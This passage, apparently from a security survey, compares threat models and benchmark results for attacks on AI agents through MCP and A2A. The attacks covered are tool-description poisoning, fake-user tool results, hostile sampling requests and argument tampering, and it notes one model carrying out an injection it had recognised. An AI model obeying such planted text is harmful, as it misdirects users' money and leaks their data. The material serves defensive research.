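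Narrow permissions can still limit the damage. If the reviewer's assistant had held a token for only the project under review, the planted text could not have reached the other wiki. Asking for extra permissions only when a task needs them also gives the user a chance to notice an odd request, such as one to open another project during an ordinary code review. This protection weakens with use, because MCP recommends that clients asking for a new permission also request the ones they already had, so that they don't lose them. An assistant that has done many different jobs can therefore end up with a token nearly as broad as the one the guide warns against. The clerk's assistant, whose job is to make payments, needs permission to make them from the first day.

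## How published frameworks list and rank the threats

Researchers have no standard threat model for agent protocols, but they share several lists of threats. Most of these lists name what could go wrong but not who could cause it or from what position. The lists also count different things, so their totals can't be compared, and one attack can fall under several headings.

### STRIDE and the six kinds of harm

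STRIDE, an older method from ordinary software security, sorts threats by the harm they do.

| Harm | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fraudster's server poses as the payments firm |
| Tampering | A gateway changes the account number |
| Repudiation | The email vendor denies altering an invoice, and no log proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Someone reads the mailbox |
| Denial of service | The credit agent never finishes its task |
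| Elevation of privilege | Text from the email server triggers a payment |

An analyst asks which of the six kinds of threat could occur in each part of a system. Huang and colleagues did this for the host and its clients, the language model, the tool server, outside data stores and the login service, and found 57 threats. They then scored the threats with DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and gave tool poisoning 46.5 out of 50. They also write that tool poisoning ranks first in a well-known list of risks, but the first entry is prompt injection, and tool poisoning is only one form of it.

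*MCPThreatHive* (2026), which describes a system for collecting reports of MCP threats, is only partly right to object that STRIDE assumes software with predictable behaviour and doesn't naturally cover attacks on a model's reasoning. STRIDE doesn't record the cause of an attack, which largely determines the remedy. But it can still classify the effect, since a changed account number is tampering whether the attacker exploited a bug or persuaded a model, and the paper still uses STRIDE's six categories to sort threats.

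### MAESTRO and the layers of an agent system

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Ken Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO, which sorts threats by the layer of the system where they arise. The seven layers are the model, the data, the agent software, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. (Ken Huang is not the Huang who led the MCP study.)

Huang and Habler applied the MAESTRO framework to A2A in the month of the protocol's release (*Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, 2025). They put A2A mainly in the agent software layer and gave each threat a rating and a set of remedies. For example, they rated the threat of a fake server posing as a trusted company as high and listed ten remedies, from signed agent cards to decoy servers.

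The layers overlap a good deal. Huang and Habler list hostile text in a message to an agent as evasion in the model layer, data poisoning in the data layer and message injection in the agent software layer. They rate all three high, so a company that counted its high risks would count the same message three times. The repetition does bring out different remedies, such as checking the model's output, tracing where data came from and signing messages.

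### The OWASP lists

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, has one top ten for applications built on language models and another, dated 2026, for agents. Both lists mix different kinds of entries. In the first, prompt injection is an attack, disclosure of sensitive information is a harm, and excessive agency (an agent having more power than it needs) is a weakness. The agent list includes goal hijacking, abuse of identity and privilege, and unexpected code execution.

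The same OWASP code can refer to different threats in different editions, so comparing papers by code requires checking which edition each one uses. For example, LLM02 means insecure output handling in Huang and colleagues' paper but sensitive information disclosure in *MCP-38*, which uses the 2025 list.

Huang and colleagues also cite a top-ten list of MCP client risks from the Model Context Protocol Security Working Group. The first entry, connecting to a malicious server, is unusual because it specifies where the attacker is. They note that the list includes no way to test for any of the risks.

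### How *MCP-38* arrived at 38 threats

Shen, Toyoda and Leung wanted a list tied to particular parts of MCP, and built it in March 2026 in four steps.

1. They split MCP into four surfaces (the user's approvals, the client, the messages and the server) and asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each.
2. They compared the candidates with both OWASP lists, with earlier MCP research and with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. They merged candidates that shared a cause and a surface, and split those that needed different remedies.
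3. They dropped any candidate without documented evidence. A laboratory demonstration was enough, so a place on the list doesn't mean that anyone has used the attack in earnest.
4. They grouped the remaining 38 by remedy, into five categories.

| Category | Main remedy |
|---|---|
| Manipulated tool descriptions and names | Check and clean what servers declare |
| Prompt injection | Isolate outside content in the host |
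| Identity, trust and supply chain | Signatures and secure coding |
| Access control and drifting goals | Enforced policies at run time |
| Data theft and overuse of resources | Monitor data flows and set quotas |

Grouping threats by remedy is the most useful idea in any of these frameworks, because a company can see which attacks a purchase would address. The entries still overlap, so the total of 38 depends on how finely the researchers divided the problem. "Resource content poisoning" and "indirect prompt injection" both cover instructions in files and web pages that tools return, but they sit in different categories with different remedies. "Missing integrity verification" is a weakness that allows another entry, change after approval.

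### One poisoned description, many categories

Suppose the email server's tool description tells the model to copy a private file into a search term. Each framework files this attack differently.

| Framework | Category |
|---|---|
| STRIDE, as *MCP-38* applies it | Tampering |
| MAESTRO | Probably agent software, but also model or data |
| OWASP list for language models | Prompt injection |
| OWASP list for agents | Probably goal hijacking |
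| Top ten for MCP clients | Connecting to a malicious server |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Supply chain compromise |
| *MCP-38* | Tool description poisoning, in the first category |

The entries marked "probably" are inferences, because Huang and Habler discuss agent cards and messages, not tool descriptions. *MCP-38* gives the ATT&CK entry as an example of a forced fit, because ATT&CK describes actions such as opening files and network connections and has no natural category for text that influences a model's output.

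Small changes to the attack also change its category in *MCP-38*. If the instruction is in the input schema, *MCP-38* classifies the attack as "full schema poisoning". If the operator adds the instruction after the company has approved the tool, the attack is classified as a change after approval, and the main remedy becomes signatures instead of cleaning text. An analyst could reasonably choose a different STRIDE category from *MCP-38*'s, because the same attack can do several kinds of harm, including disclosing information by copying the file.

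Papers also use the term "tool poisoning" differently. Huang and colleagues use it for instructions planted in a tool's metadata. Anbiaee and colleagues use it for a tool whose name or description gets the client to choose it over a legitimate one, which needs no planted instruction. Findings about one attack therefore don't necessarily apply to the other.

### Twelve weaknesses in four protocols

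In February 2026, Anbiaee and colleagues listed and rated threats across MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP. They followed a risk assessment guide from NIST, the US standards agency, and organized their assessment by weakness, meaning a safeguard that is missing, weak or optional. They assigned twelve weaknesses to three stages in the life of an agent or tool.

| Stage | Weakness | MCP | A2A | Agora | ANP |
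|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Weak identity checks | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation | Registration files that anyone can alter | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Creation | Names that can collide | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation | No basic security policy | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Operation | Unverified executable components | High | Medium | High | High |
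| Operation | Weak control over shared data | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Operation | Broader permissions than needed | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Operation | No limits on the rate of requests | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Update | Old credentials that stay valid | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Update | No protection against a return to old versions | High | Medium | High | Medium |
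| Update | Unverified updates | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Update | Uncontrolled changes in dependencies | High | Medium | High | Medium |

Each rating comes from the formula

R = L × I,

where L is the likelihood that someone exploits the weakness and I is the impact if they do. Both run from 1 (low) to 3 (high). A product of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high.

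For weak identity checks in MCP, Anbiaee and colleagues set the likelihood at 3 because tools can register without strict proof of identity. They set the impact at 3 because an impostor would undermine every later decision that relies on that identity. Multiplying the two gives 9, a high risk. They give A2A 2 × 2 = 4 because agents log in with OAuth and a leaked token usually does only local damage. They give ANP 1 × 2 = 2 because its decentralized identifiers make impersonation hard.

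MCP and Agora have the worst ratings, with ten high ones each. ANP has two high ratings and the only two low ones. A2A has one high rating, for flooding, and eleven medium ones, although Anbiaee and colleagues call its risk moderate throughout in the accompanying text. Whether A2A or ANP is safer depends on how much weight one gives to the high and low ratings. Adding up the products wouldn't settle the question, since they use them only to look up a category.

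### How much the ratings can support

The ratings rest on expert judgment about the protocols' designs. Anbiaee and colleagues reasonably say that the protocols were too new for incident data to be used, but some of the judgments look doubtful. All eleven of A2A's medium ratings are 2 × 2, and nine of MCP's twelve ratings are 3 × 3. The raters may have scored their general impression of each protocol more than its individual weaknesses.

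MCP's high rating for data sharing is based on the assumption that agents give tools the user's whole context by default, but the protocol's architecture calls for each server to receive only what it needs. A host could ignore this, but that would be the host's fault. A2A gets credit for OAuth, which MCP also has as an option. A2A's medium rating for data sharing is right only if leaks are limited to parts of particular messages. Lotfi and colleagues later found that A2A's rules let one client enter another's conversation and draw on its history, which seems to justify a higher rating.

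Anbiaee and colleagues deliberately left out attacker profiles, such as amateurs or state-backed groups, and assumed one capable attacker so that the ratings would describe the protocols regardless of who attacks them. This makes comparison simpler, but it's hard to say how likely an attack is without saying who might try it. Registering an impostor server may require only an account on a registry, while slipping hostile code into an established vendor's update requires control of the vendor's systems. Both get the highest likelihood score for MCP. A furniture maker that buys from two well-known vendors should worry much less about the impostor than one that picks servers from a public list.

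The assessment also predates MCP's July 2026 revision. The new login rules might improve some of the reasoning about credentials, but they probably wouldn't improve most of the ten high ratings, because the revision doesn't require signed tools or pinned versions. Anbiaee and colleagues tested one of the weaknesses in the experiment with two payment tools of the same name. The result supports their claim that the weakness exists, but it doesn't show how likely that weakness or any of the other eleven is.

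Expert ratings like these can still be useful if readers know they are judgments. Goujon (2026) also rates countermeasures to MCP and A2A threats by expert judgment in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, and labels the ratings as heuristics that measurements could overturn.

### Whether the tool server is a servant or the attacker

Lotfi and colleagues describe tool servers as under "full host control". An analyst who took this literally would leave hostile tool servers out of the threat model. Huang and colleagues, however, assume an attacker who runs or has taken over a tool server, and *MCP-38* treats server-supplied text as a main route of attack.

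Remote tool servers are opaque too, so overstating the host's control weakens Lotfi and colleagues' argument that A2A has the broader attack surface because remote agents are opaque. The overstatement doesn't affect their eleven findings, which concern only A2A.

Anbiaee and colleagues instead rate MCP as far riskier than A2A. Much of this disagreement comes from how the two groups treat optional safeguards. Lotfi and colleagues turn them all on and look for what still goes wrong, while Anbiaee and colleagues mark a protocol down if a safeguard is optional. Several of MCP's high risk ratings concern a lack of signatures or version pinning, which a careful company can partly add itself. The gaps that Lotfi and colleagues find in A2A remain with every safeguard on, so no A2A setting can close them. Anbiaee and colleagues' list is therefore more relevant to a company that installs whatever a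 registry offers, and Lotfi and colleagues' list to one with strict controls.

Researchers also disagree about who should fix a poisoned tool description. Huang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability entirely to the client, because it passes the description to the model unchecked. Anbiaee and colleagues want the protocol to tie each tool to a verified provider. This would stop impostors, but a verified provider could still write a poisoned description.

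### Attackers that the lists leave out

These frameworks give little attention to a host that deceives its own user. The host holds the tokens and displays the approval window, so a dishonest one could show the user one account number and send the money to another. Lotfi and colleagues consider a hostile client, but only as a threat to the remote agent and other clients. Anbiaee and colleagues list hacked agents as a threat source, which could include a hijacked host, but none of their twelve weaknesses concerns this deception.

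*MCP-38* and MAESTRO also leave out the company that supplies the model. *MCP-38*'s four surfaces don't include it, and the threats that Huang and Habler list in MAESTRO's model layer come from outsiders who trick the model or try to copy it. A dishonest provider is a plausible attacker, because it would have at least as much access as the model routers that rewrote tool calls.

A study of protocols can reasonably assume that the host is trustworthy, because no message rule can protect a user from the program that displays the messages. But the study should state this assumption so that buyers know to examine the host separately. The furniture maker could also have the payments firm confirm the payee and account number directly with the clerk, through a channel that neither the host nor the model controls.

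Some frameworks include failures that involve no attacker. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) lists unintentional prompt injection, in which a badly worded request or a long conversation leads an agent away from its instructions. Anbiaee and colleagues also count configuration errors and mismatched versions as threat sources. A threat model that begins with an attacker won't cover the €4,000 the company loses if the assistant pays the timber merchant twice because the clerk's request was ambiguous.

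## Measurements of attack success with and without a protocol

Researchers can measure how much a protocol adds to the risk by running the same attacks through both the protocol and direct function calls, in which a developer connects each tool to the model with custom code. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) reports such a comparison for MCP.

The attacker controls one of the tool servers connected to a host and can plant text in web pages or documents that honest servers fetch, but can't change the model or the host. The researchers used five servers. Four handled files, code repositories, a database and Slack messages, and the fifth was hostile and built for the test. Of the 847 scenarios, 710 were adapted from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and 137 were new attacks aimed at features of MCP. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Attack texts, prompts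 and network delays were the same in both conditions.

| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text in data that a server offers | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Hostile text in a tool's result | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| One server's text misuses another server's tools | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Hostile request for a completion ("sampling") | Not possible | 67.2% | None |
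| Overall, as reported | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

Attack success also rose with the number of connected servers, one of which was always hostile. The cascade rate is how often the attack also compromised the work of other servers.

| | One server | Two servers | Three servers | Five servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| Cascade rate | None | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

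These success rates closely fit a simple formula, in which n is the number of servers:

success ≈ 1 − 0.522 × 0.8^(n − 1).

Each extra server cuts the attack's chance of failure by about a fifth, as if it gave the attacker another try at finding a useful tool. Four data points are too few to confirm this pattern. There are also no comparable figures for direct calls, so an agent with five sets of directly connected tools might show the same rise in attack success.

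### Completions requested by a server

Sampling reverses the usual direction of a request. An email server without a model of its own could use it to have the host's model summarize a long thread. The server sends messages to the host, the host passes them to the model, and the model's text goes back to the server.

The server can label its messages as coming from the user. A hostile email server could therefore send an instruction that looks to the model like a request from the clerk. In AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the attacker can't do this. Maloyan and Namiot examined three hosts (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue), and none showed users which messages came from a server.

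Sampling attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4% against GPT-4o and 72.1% against Llama 3.1 70B. They leaked private context in 42 to 61% of cases, depending on the model, and persisted into later sessions in 32 to 45%.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated sampling in July 2026. Its *Deprecated features* says the server should return a result that asks for more input, after which the client repeats the call. Under MCP's guidance, new implementations should not adopt deprecated features, but its register lists none as removed yet. A host that refuses sampling requests already avoids this attack.

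### Problems with the comparison

The abstract states that MCP raises attack success by "23–41%". The differences in the results table range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points, so the abstract's range leaves out the smallest. The abstract also gives percentage points as percentages. The largest difference, from 19.7% to 61.3%, is 41.6 points, but the success rate roughly triples. Later papers have repeated the claim, including *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026).

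The overall rates may cover different scenarios, because sampling has no equivalent in direct calls. The 26.4% for direct calls is the unweighted average of its three rows. The same average for MCP would be 53.7%, or 57.1% with sampling included, but the reported rate is 52.8%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the data without sampling and gives 53.7%, which is still roughly double the rate for direct calls.

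The size of the protocol's effect is harder to explain, because the model reads the same hostile text in both conditions. Maloyan and Namiot attribute it to MCP's lack of isolation between servers, but direct function calls usually put every tool's output into one context too. The two setups may have presented the text differently, for example with different labels around tool results. The paper doesn't describe how either setup laid out the text, so some of the gap could come from the researchers' own software.

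The study is also dated. It uses models from 2024 and analyses a December 2024 version of MCP, which had been revised three times by the time the paper appeared.

### AttestMCP and its cost in completed tasks

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension called AttestMCP. Each server gets a signed certificate listing what it may do, and each message carries a code that proves which server sent it and a one-time number that prevents replay. AttestMCP also labels sampling requests with their origin and requires the user's permission before data passes between servers.

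With AttestMCP, overall attack success fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. The rate fell to 18.4% for planted text, 14.2% for hostile tool results, 8.7% for attacks across servers and 11.3% for sampling. AttestMCP added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the certificate check was cached, which a user would not notice.

The 8.7% figure is doubtful because the same figure appears for a stricter setting than the default. A separate test compared three levels of isolation.

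| Data flow between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, as in MCP | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User must approve it (AttestMCP's default) | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

If the default setting really lets 31.7% of these attacks through, the plain average of AttestMCP's four rows rises from about 13% to 19%. That would still be a large improvement on MCP, but strict isolation prevents the agent from completing about a third of the tasks it otherwise could. The furniture maker's assistant would be useless for paying invoices under strict isolation, since that job requires moving details from the email server to the payments server. Under the default, the clerk would have to approve this transfer every Friday, and would probably soon stop reading the requests.

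The researchers acknowledge this fatigue and say their results assume users who read each request carefully. They also didn't test attackers who try to get around AttestMCP. A certificate doesn't stop an honest server from relaying a hostile email, so the paper doesn't fully explain why the success rate for planted text fell from 47.8% to 18.4%. A simpler defence, a system prompt instruction not to pass data between servers without confirmation, reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks only from 61.3% to 47.2%.

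### A comparison with the opposite result

In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) ran 3,250 scenarios on seven models. Overall, attacks succeeded less often through MCP (62.6%) than through direct function calls (73.5%).

The mix of attacks explains much of the disagreement. Many of the scenarios involve ordinary software attacks, such as intercepting a tool call or inserting malformed data. These succeeded 88.0% of the time with direct calls and 57% with MCP, which runs tools in separate servers. Attacks on the model itself, such as prompt injection, succeeded 59% of the time with direct calls and 68.3% with MCP. Both studies therefore found MCP more vulnerable to attacks on the model, though the gap here is much smaller than in most of Maloyan and Namiot's results.

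Some of the other figures are hard to trust. For simple attacks, one passage gives 56% for direct calls and 60% for MCP, while another gives 45.3% and 38.7%, which changes the winner. The results for chained attacks also conflict with the paper's own formula. A chain succeeds only if every stage does, so its probability is

P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is a stage's chance of success once the earlier stages have worked. Adding a stage can never raise this product. Yet in one direct-call setup, measured success rose from 35% for one step to 95% for five. Either the longer chains had easier stages, or the language model that judged the results counted partial success.

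### Poisoned descriptions in MCPTox

Other benchmarks test only with MCP, but they give the attacker control of a tool or a server. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker write only a tool description. It uses 353 tools from 45 real servers and adds a poisoned tool to the model's context. The poisoned tool never has to run. Its description is meant to make the model misuse a legitimate tool when the user asks for something ordinary, such as a new file.

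Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for o1-mini. The most effective kind of attack altered an argument in a call that the user wanted, and it succeeded 46.7% of the time. In the invoice example, this would mean paying the right amount to the wrong account. Every model refused fewer than 3% of the attacks.

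Wang and colleagues also moved attack texts from InjecAgent into tool descriptions, where they almost stopped working. Qwen3-8B with reasoning followed 0.1% of them, compared with 41.8% of the texts written for MCPTox. A tool result arrives while the model is deciding what to do next, so a bare command can be enough. A description is in the context from the start, and an instruction there works better if it says when to act and gives a reason. The test covered only one model, with and without reasoning, but it shows that a model's resistance to hostile tool results is weak evidence of its resistance to hostile descriptions.

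The scoring counts an attack as successful as soon as the model proposes a harmful call, without running anything, so a real host might still block the call. But it counts an attack as failed if the model calls the poisoned tool itself, which happened in 18.9% of failures. An attacker who ran that tool's server would receive the call and any private data in its arguments.

### A whole hostile server in MSB

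*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhang who led the AgentWorm study) models an attacker who runs an entire server and controls its tools' names, descriptions, parameters and results. The attacker can also poison outside data, but can't tamper with the model or the user's messages. The benchmark combines 65 user tasks with 405 attack tools to produce 2,000 cases. It runs real tools, then checks the workspace for effects such as a changed file.

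Attack success rates averaged 40.35% across ten models, ranging from 19.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 60.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1. They also differed widely between attacks. The paper's introduction mentions nine models and a peak of 75.83%, which doesn't match its results table.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded parameter | The tool asks for information it doesn't need | 76.5% |
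| Fake user | The tool's result poses as a message from the user | 45.7% |
| False error | The result claims that an extra step is required | 39.2% |
| Poisoned description | The description contains an instruction | 20.2% |
| Poisoned data | An honest tool fetches text with an instruction | 20.0% |

The last row shows results for ordinary indirect prompt injection. Attackers who controlled the tool's results succeeded about twice as often against the same ten models. This is better evidence of how the attacker's position affects success than a comparison between two benchmarks. The comparison is still rough, because the attacks are worded differently and the rates for poisoned data are all multiples of 5%, which suggests as few as 20 cases per model.

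The 76.5% figure is less serious than it sounds, because the unneeded parameter in the paper's example asks for the name of the language model, which many agents would have no reason to protect. GPT-5 supplied such information in 98.75% of cases, but the fake-user attack succeeded against it in only 0.33%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a classifier that detects risky tool use. To weigh security against usefulness, they multiply the share of tasks completed under attack, U, by the share of attacks that fail:

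score = U × (1 − attack success rate).

The classifier cut average attack success from 40.4% to 28.7%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%. The average score rose only slightly, from 33.7% to 34.9%, and GPT-5's score got worse.

### Three kinds of attacker in MCP-SafetyBench

In *MCP-SafetyBench*, Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 245 cases built on real MCP servers, with tasks such as financial analysis and web search. The attack comes from a hostile server in about 75% of the cases, from tampering with the host in 12%, and from the user's request in 13%. One hostile server changes a stock symbol, so a user who asks about Johnson & Johnson gets data on Tesla.

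Overall attack success ranged from 29.8% against Qwen3-235B to 48.2% against o4-mini. Attacks on the host succeeded 81.9% of the time, and one that forges identity data worked in every case on every model. These host results are weak evidence of how well the models resist attack, because the attacker had already altered the program that passes them their messages. Without the host attacks, the average across models would fall from 39.9% to roughly 34%.

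Attacks tended to succeed more often against models that completed more tasks. No model completed more than 21.2% of its tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the agent never got far enough to carry them out. Adding a safety warning to the user's request lowered the average attack success rate by only 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

### Results for newer models

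In July, Shaikh and Montaruli ran the most useful recent test, reported in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). They connected agents to a benign server with file and web tools and to a hostile server that controlled its own descriptions, schemas and results. They planted a secret in the workspace and used a decoy address to record anything sent to the attacker. They tried 45 attacks on 18 models through 12 frameworks (software libraries for building agents).

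| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |
| All 18 models | 22.9% |

The best of these models resist hostile servers far better than the models in the older benchmarks did. But the attacks were static and came from published techniques, so developers may have trained their models against similar ones. An adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a prompt injection but still carried it out.

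The frameworks did little to prevent attacks. Nine of the 12 had pooled success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none deliberately checked tool descriptions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects duplicate tool names. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code. This makes it more plausible that a difference in layout explains part of the gap between MCP and direct calls.

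Shaikh and Montaruli also tried scanning descriptions for suspicious instructions, encoded text and unusual length. The scanner caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine contained an instruction for the model to use a different tool.

Newer models are still vulnerable to malicious tools that need no persuasive text. WebMCP, a related proposal, lets web pages offer tools to agents. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash called the malicious tool in 94 to 100% of trials on average when the attack relied only on the tool being present. When the attack depended on the tool's description, the averages ranged from 0 to 59%.

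### Why the rates don't form a ranking

Three models appear in both MSB and MCP-SafetyBench with their order reversed.

| Model | MSB | MCP-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.3% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 | 37.2% | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.5% | 31.4% |

A buyer who read only MSB would choose Gemini, and one who read only MCP-SafetyBench would choose Claude. Neither overall rate belongs to the model alone, because each is a weighted average:

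A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ,

where aᵢ is the success rate of one kind of attack and wᵢ is its share of the test. The benchmark's designers choose the shares. MSB gives its 12 attack types equal weight in the average, and nobody knows whether real attackers use them equally often. A company that trusts its tool vendors but reads strangers' email should care most about the row for poisoned data, whatever the average is.

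The measured success rate depends just as much on how success is defined. Shaikh and Montaruli counted 64.9% of their successful attacks on the basis of a tool call alone, with no recorded contact with the attacker's address. Counting only attacks that reached the address would cut the overall rate from 22.9% to about 8%, and counting only those that delivered the secret would cut it to 2.8%. The 2.8% figure understates the success of a real attack, because many of the calls went to the hostile server's own tools, which only simulated sending data.

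A low rate can also mean that the agent is bad at using tools. Attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% of the time in the July test. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how many ordinary tasks each model could finish, so DeepSeek-R1 may have failed to carry out the attacks because it couldn't use the tools well enough to do the user's work either. At the other extreme, *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports nearly 100% success against GPT-4o, compared with 42% in MCP-SafetyBench.

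Tests of defences have similar problems. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited their own MCP filter, which can allow a message, block it or refer it to a person. Its false alarm rate was 11.7% if referrals counted as alarms and 1.5% if only blocks did. The lower figure is misleading because the filter referred 68.5% of all messages to a person.

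## The two kinds of threat model compared point by point

The five attackers differ in where they stand, what they see, what they can change and how long they stay.

| | Jailbreak user | Injector of content | Tool server | Remote agent | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The user's side of the chat | Outside, in material that a tool fetches | Far end of an MCP connection | Far end of an A2A task | Between two other parties |
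| Sees | Every answer | Often nothing, sometimes whether the attack worked | The arguments of each call | The task, its background and replies to questions | Whatever passes through in plain text |
| Can change | Their own messages | The text of an email, page or data field | Descriptions, schemas, results and its own code | Its card, questions and reports, and its choice of subcontractors | Messages in both directions |
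| Duration | As many tries as the account allows | Often one delivery, though a web page can stay up for months | As long as the server stays connected | A long task, then later tasks | Every message until someone replaces it |
| Goal | A forbidden answer | An action the user didn't ask for | Data, money or control of a machine | Data, influence over decisions or more work | Credentials or altered messages |
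| Assumed honest | The developer | The user, host and tools | The user, host and usually the other servers | The user, host and login service | The parties at both ends |
| Success test | A judge rates the answer harmful | The harmful call happens | Data or money moves, or the host acts on a false result | Data leaks, or a false report changes a decision | A message arrives altered, or someone uses a copied secret |

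The two kinds of threat model overlap. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injection, lets the attacker control the output of one or more tools, much as a hostile tool server would, but the attacker inserts a fixed text that isn't tailored to the model under attack. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates injections automatically, the attacker can submit new text repeatedly but learns only whether each attempt worked. The two kinds also overlap in duration, since *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect injection as either one-shot or persistent.

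The row on who is assumed honest matters most. *AgentVisor* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, assumes that the attacker can't modify the tools or the environment they run in, so its threat model excludes hostile tool servers.

### Whether protocol attacks are only indirect injection

*SEAL* (2026), a study of tool poisoning, classifies the attack as a specific type of indirect prompt injection. This is reasonable because in both cases the user is honest, a third party writes some text, and the model does what the text says. On this view, tool descriptions, agent cards and remote agents' replies are just new places to put the text. *AutoDojo* defines injection broadly enough to also cover legitimate calls with arguments the attacker chose, such as a payment to the wrong account.

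Some protocol researchers accept much of this. Maloyan and Namiot claim that MCP's design makes prompt injection succeed more often, not that the attack is new.

Several protocol attacks don't involve deceiving a model. The confused deputy attack on a proxy server works even with the assistant switched off, and two A2A agents can wait for each other forever without reading anything malicious. Calling every harmful outside influence an injection would make the term too broad to help a developer decide what to fix. Chhabra and colleagues list prompt injection and protocol threats under separate headings, but they concede that the categories overlap and that some MCP attacks come from how agents use resources, not from the protocol alone.

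### Two questions to ask of each attack

It is more useful to sort attacks by whether a model that never obeys planted instructions would stop them, and by whether perfect authentication and authorization would.

The ideal model in the first question still uses the facts it reads, because an assistant can't pay an invoice without using the details in it. In the second question, every host, server, agent and gateway proves its identity. No intermediary can alter a message unnoticed, and no request exceeds its granted permissions, but nothing checks whether the messages are true.

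| | Perfect authentication and authorization would stop it | Perfect authentication and authorization would not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A model that ignores planted instructions would stop it | Planted text makes the model reveal a state handle, which a thief then uses; a server's sampling request poses as a message from the clerk | Instructions in an email, tool description or agent card; one server's text misuses another server's tool; instructions that spread between agents |
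| A model that ignores planted instructions would not stop it | The confused deputy on a proxy server; a token meant for another service; entry into another client's conversation; a rival payment tool with the same name; a gateway that rewrites a payment | A fabricated credit report; false skills on an agent card; hidden code in an approved tool; needless requests for data; a task that never ends |

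Planted instructions work even when login checks are perfect, because the assistant carries them out with its user's own authority. Stolen or misdirected tokens, by contrast, work however well the model behaves. Stealing a state handle through planted text requires both a model that follows the text and a server that doesn't check who owns the handle, so fixing either one prevents the theft.

Responsibility is hardest to assign for attacks that would survive both remedies. These include jailbreaks, even though they exploit a flaw in the model. A jailbreak is the user's own request, so it isn't a planted instruction, and the user is entitled to send messages. Stopping it requires a model that refuses the request itself.

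### Fabricated results and other doubtful cases

A fabricated credit report could count as injection under a definition as broad as *AutoDojo*'s, because the attacker's text changes what the agent does. But the report contains no instructions. It deceives the agent, just as it could deceive a human clerk into paying the merchant. A model could be immune to this kind of deception only if it stopped relying on credit reports.

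Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, tested how well false information misleads agents when it contains no instructions. Their attacker, the "Man-in-the-Tool", changes what tools return. In one test, five older models judged whether claims were true using search results in which the researchers had replaced some passages with false ones. With half the passages false, GPT-4o's confident verdicts were wrong 58.0% of the time, compared with an error rate of 4.7% without the attack. On average, neutral prose in the style of a news agency misled the models more than formal, citation-heavy prose did. In another test, fake papers cited each other in a circle, and GPT-4o entered the loop in 94.6% of runs. An agent can use up all its allowed steps in such a loop without accepting any false claim.

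Defences against planted instructions also do badly against false values. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who change only one argument of the requested action, such as the account that receives a payment. They built 144 test cases on AgentDojo's environments and ran them with Qwen3.6-27B as the agent.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
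|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| Spotlighting | 69.4% | 92.4% |
| MELON | 79.2% | 86.8% |
| CaMeL, with security policies | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| AuthorityFlow, the researchers' own defence | 9.0% | 82.6% |

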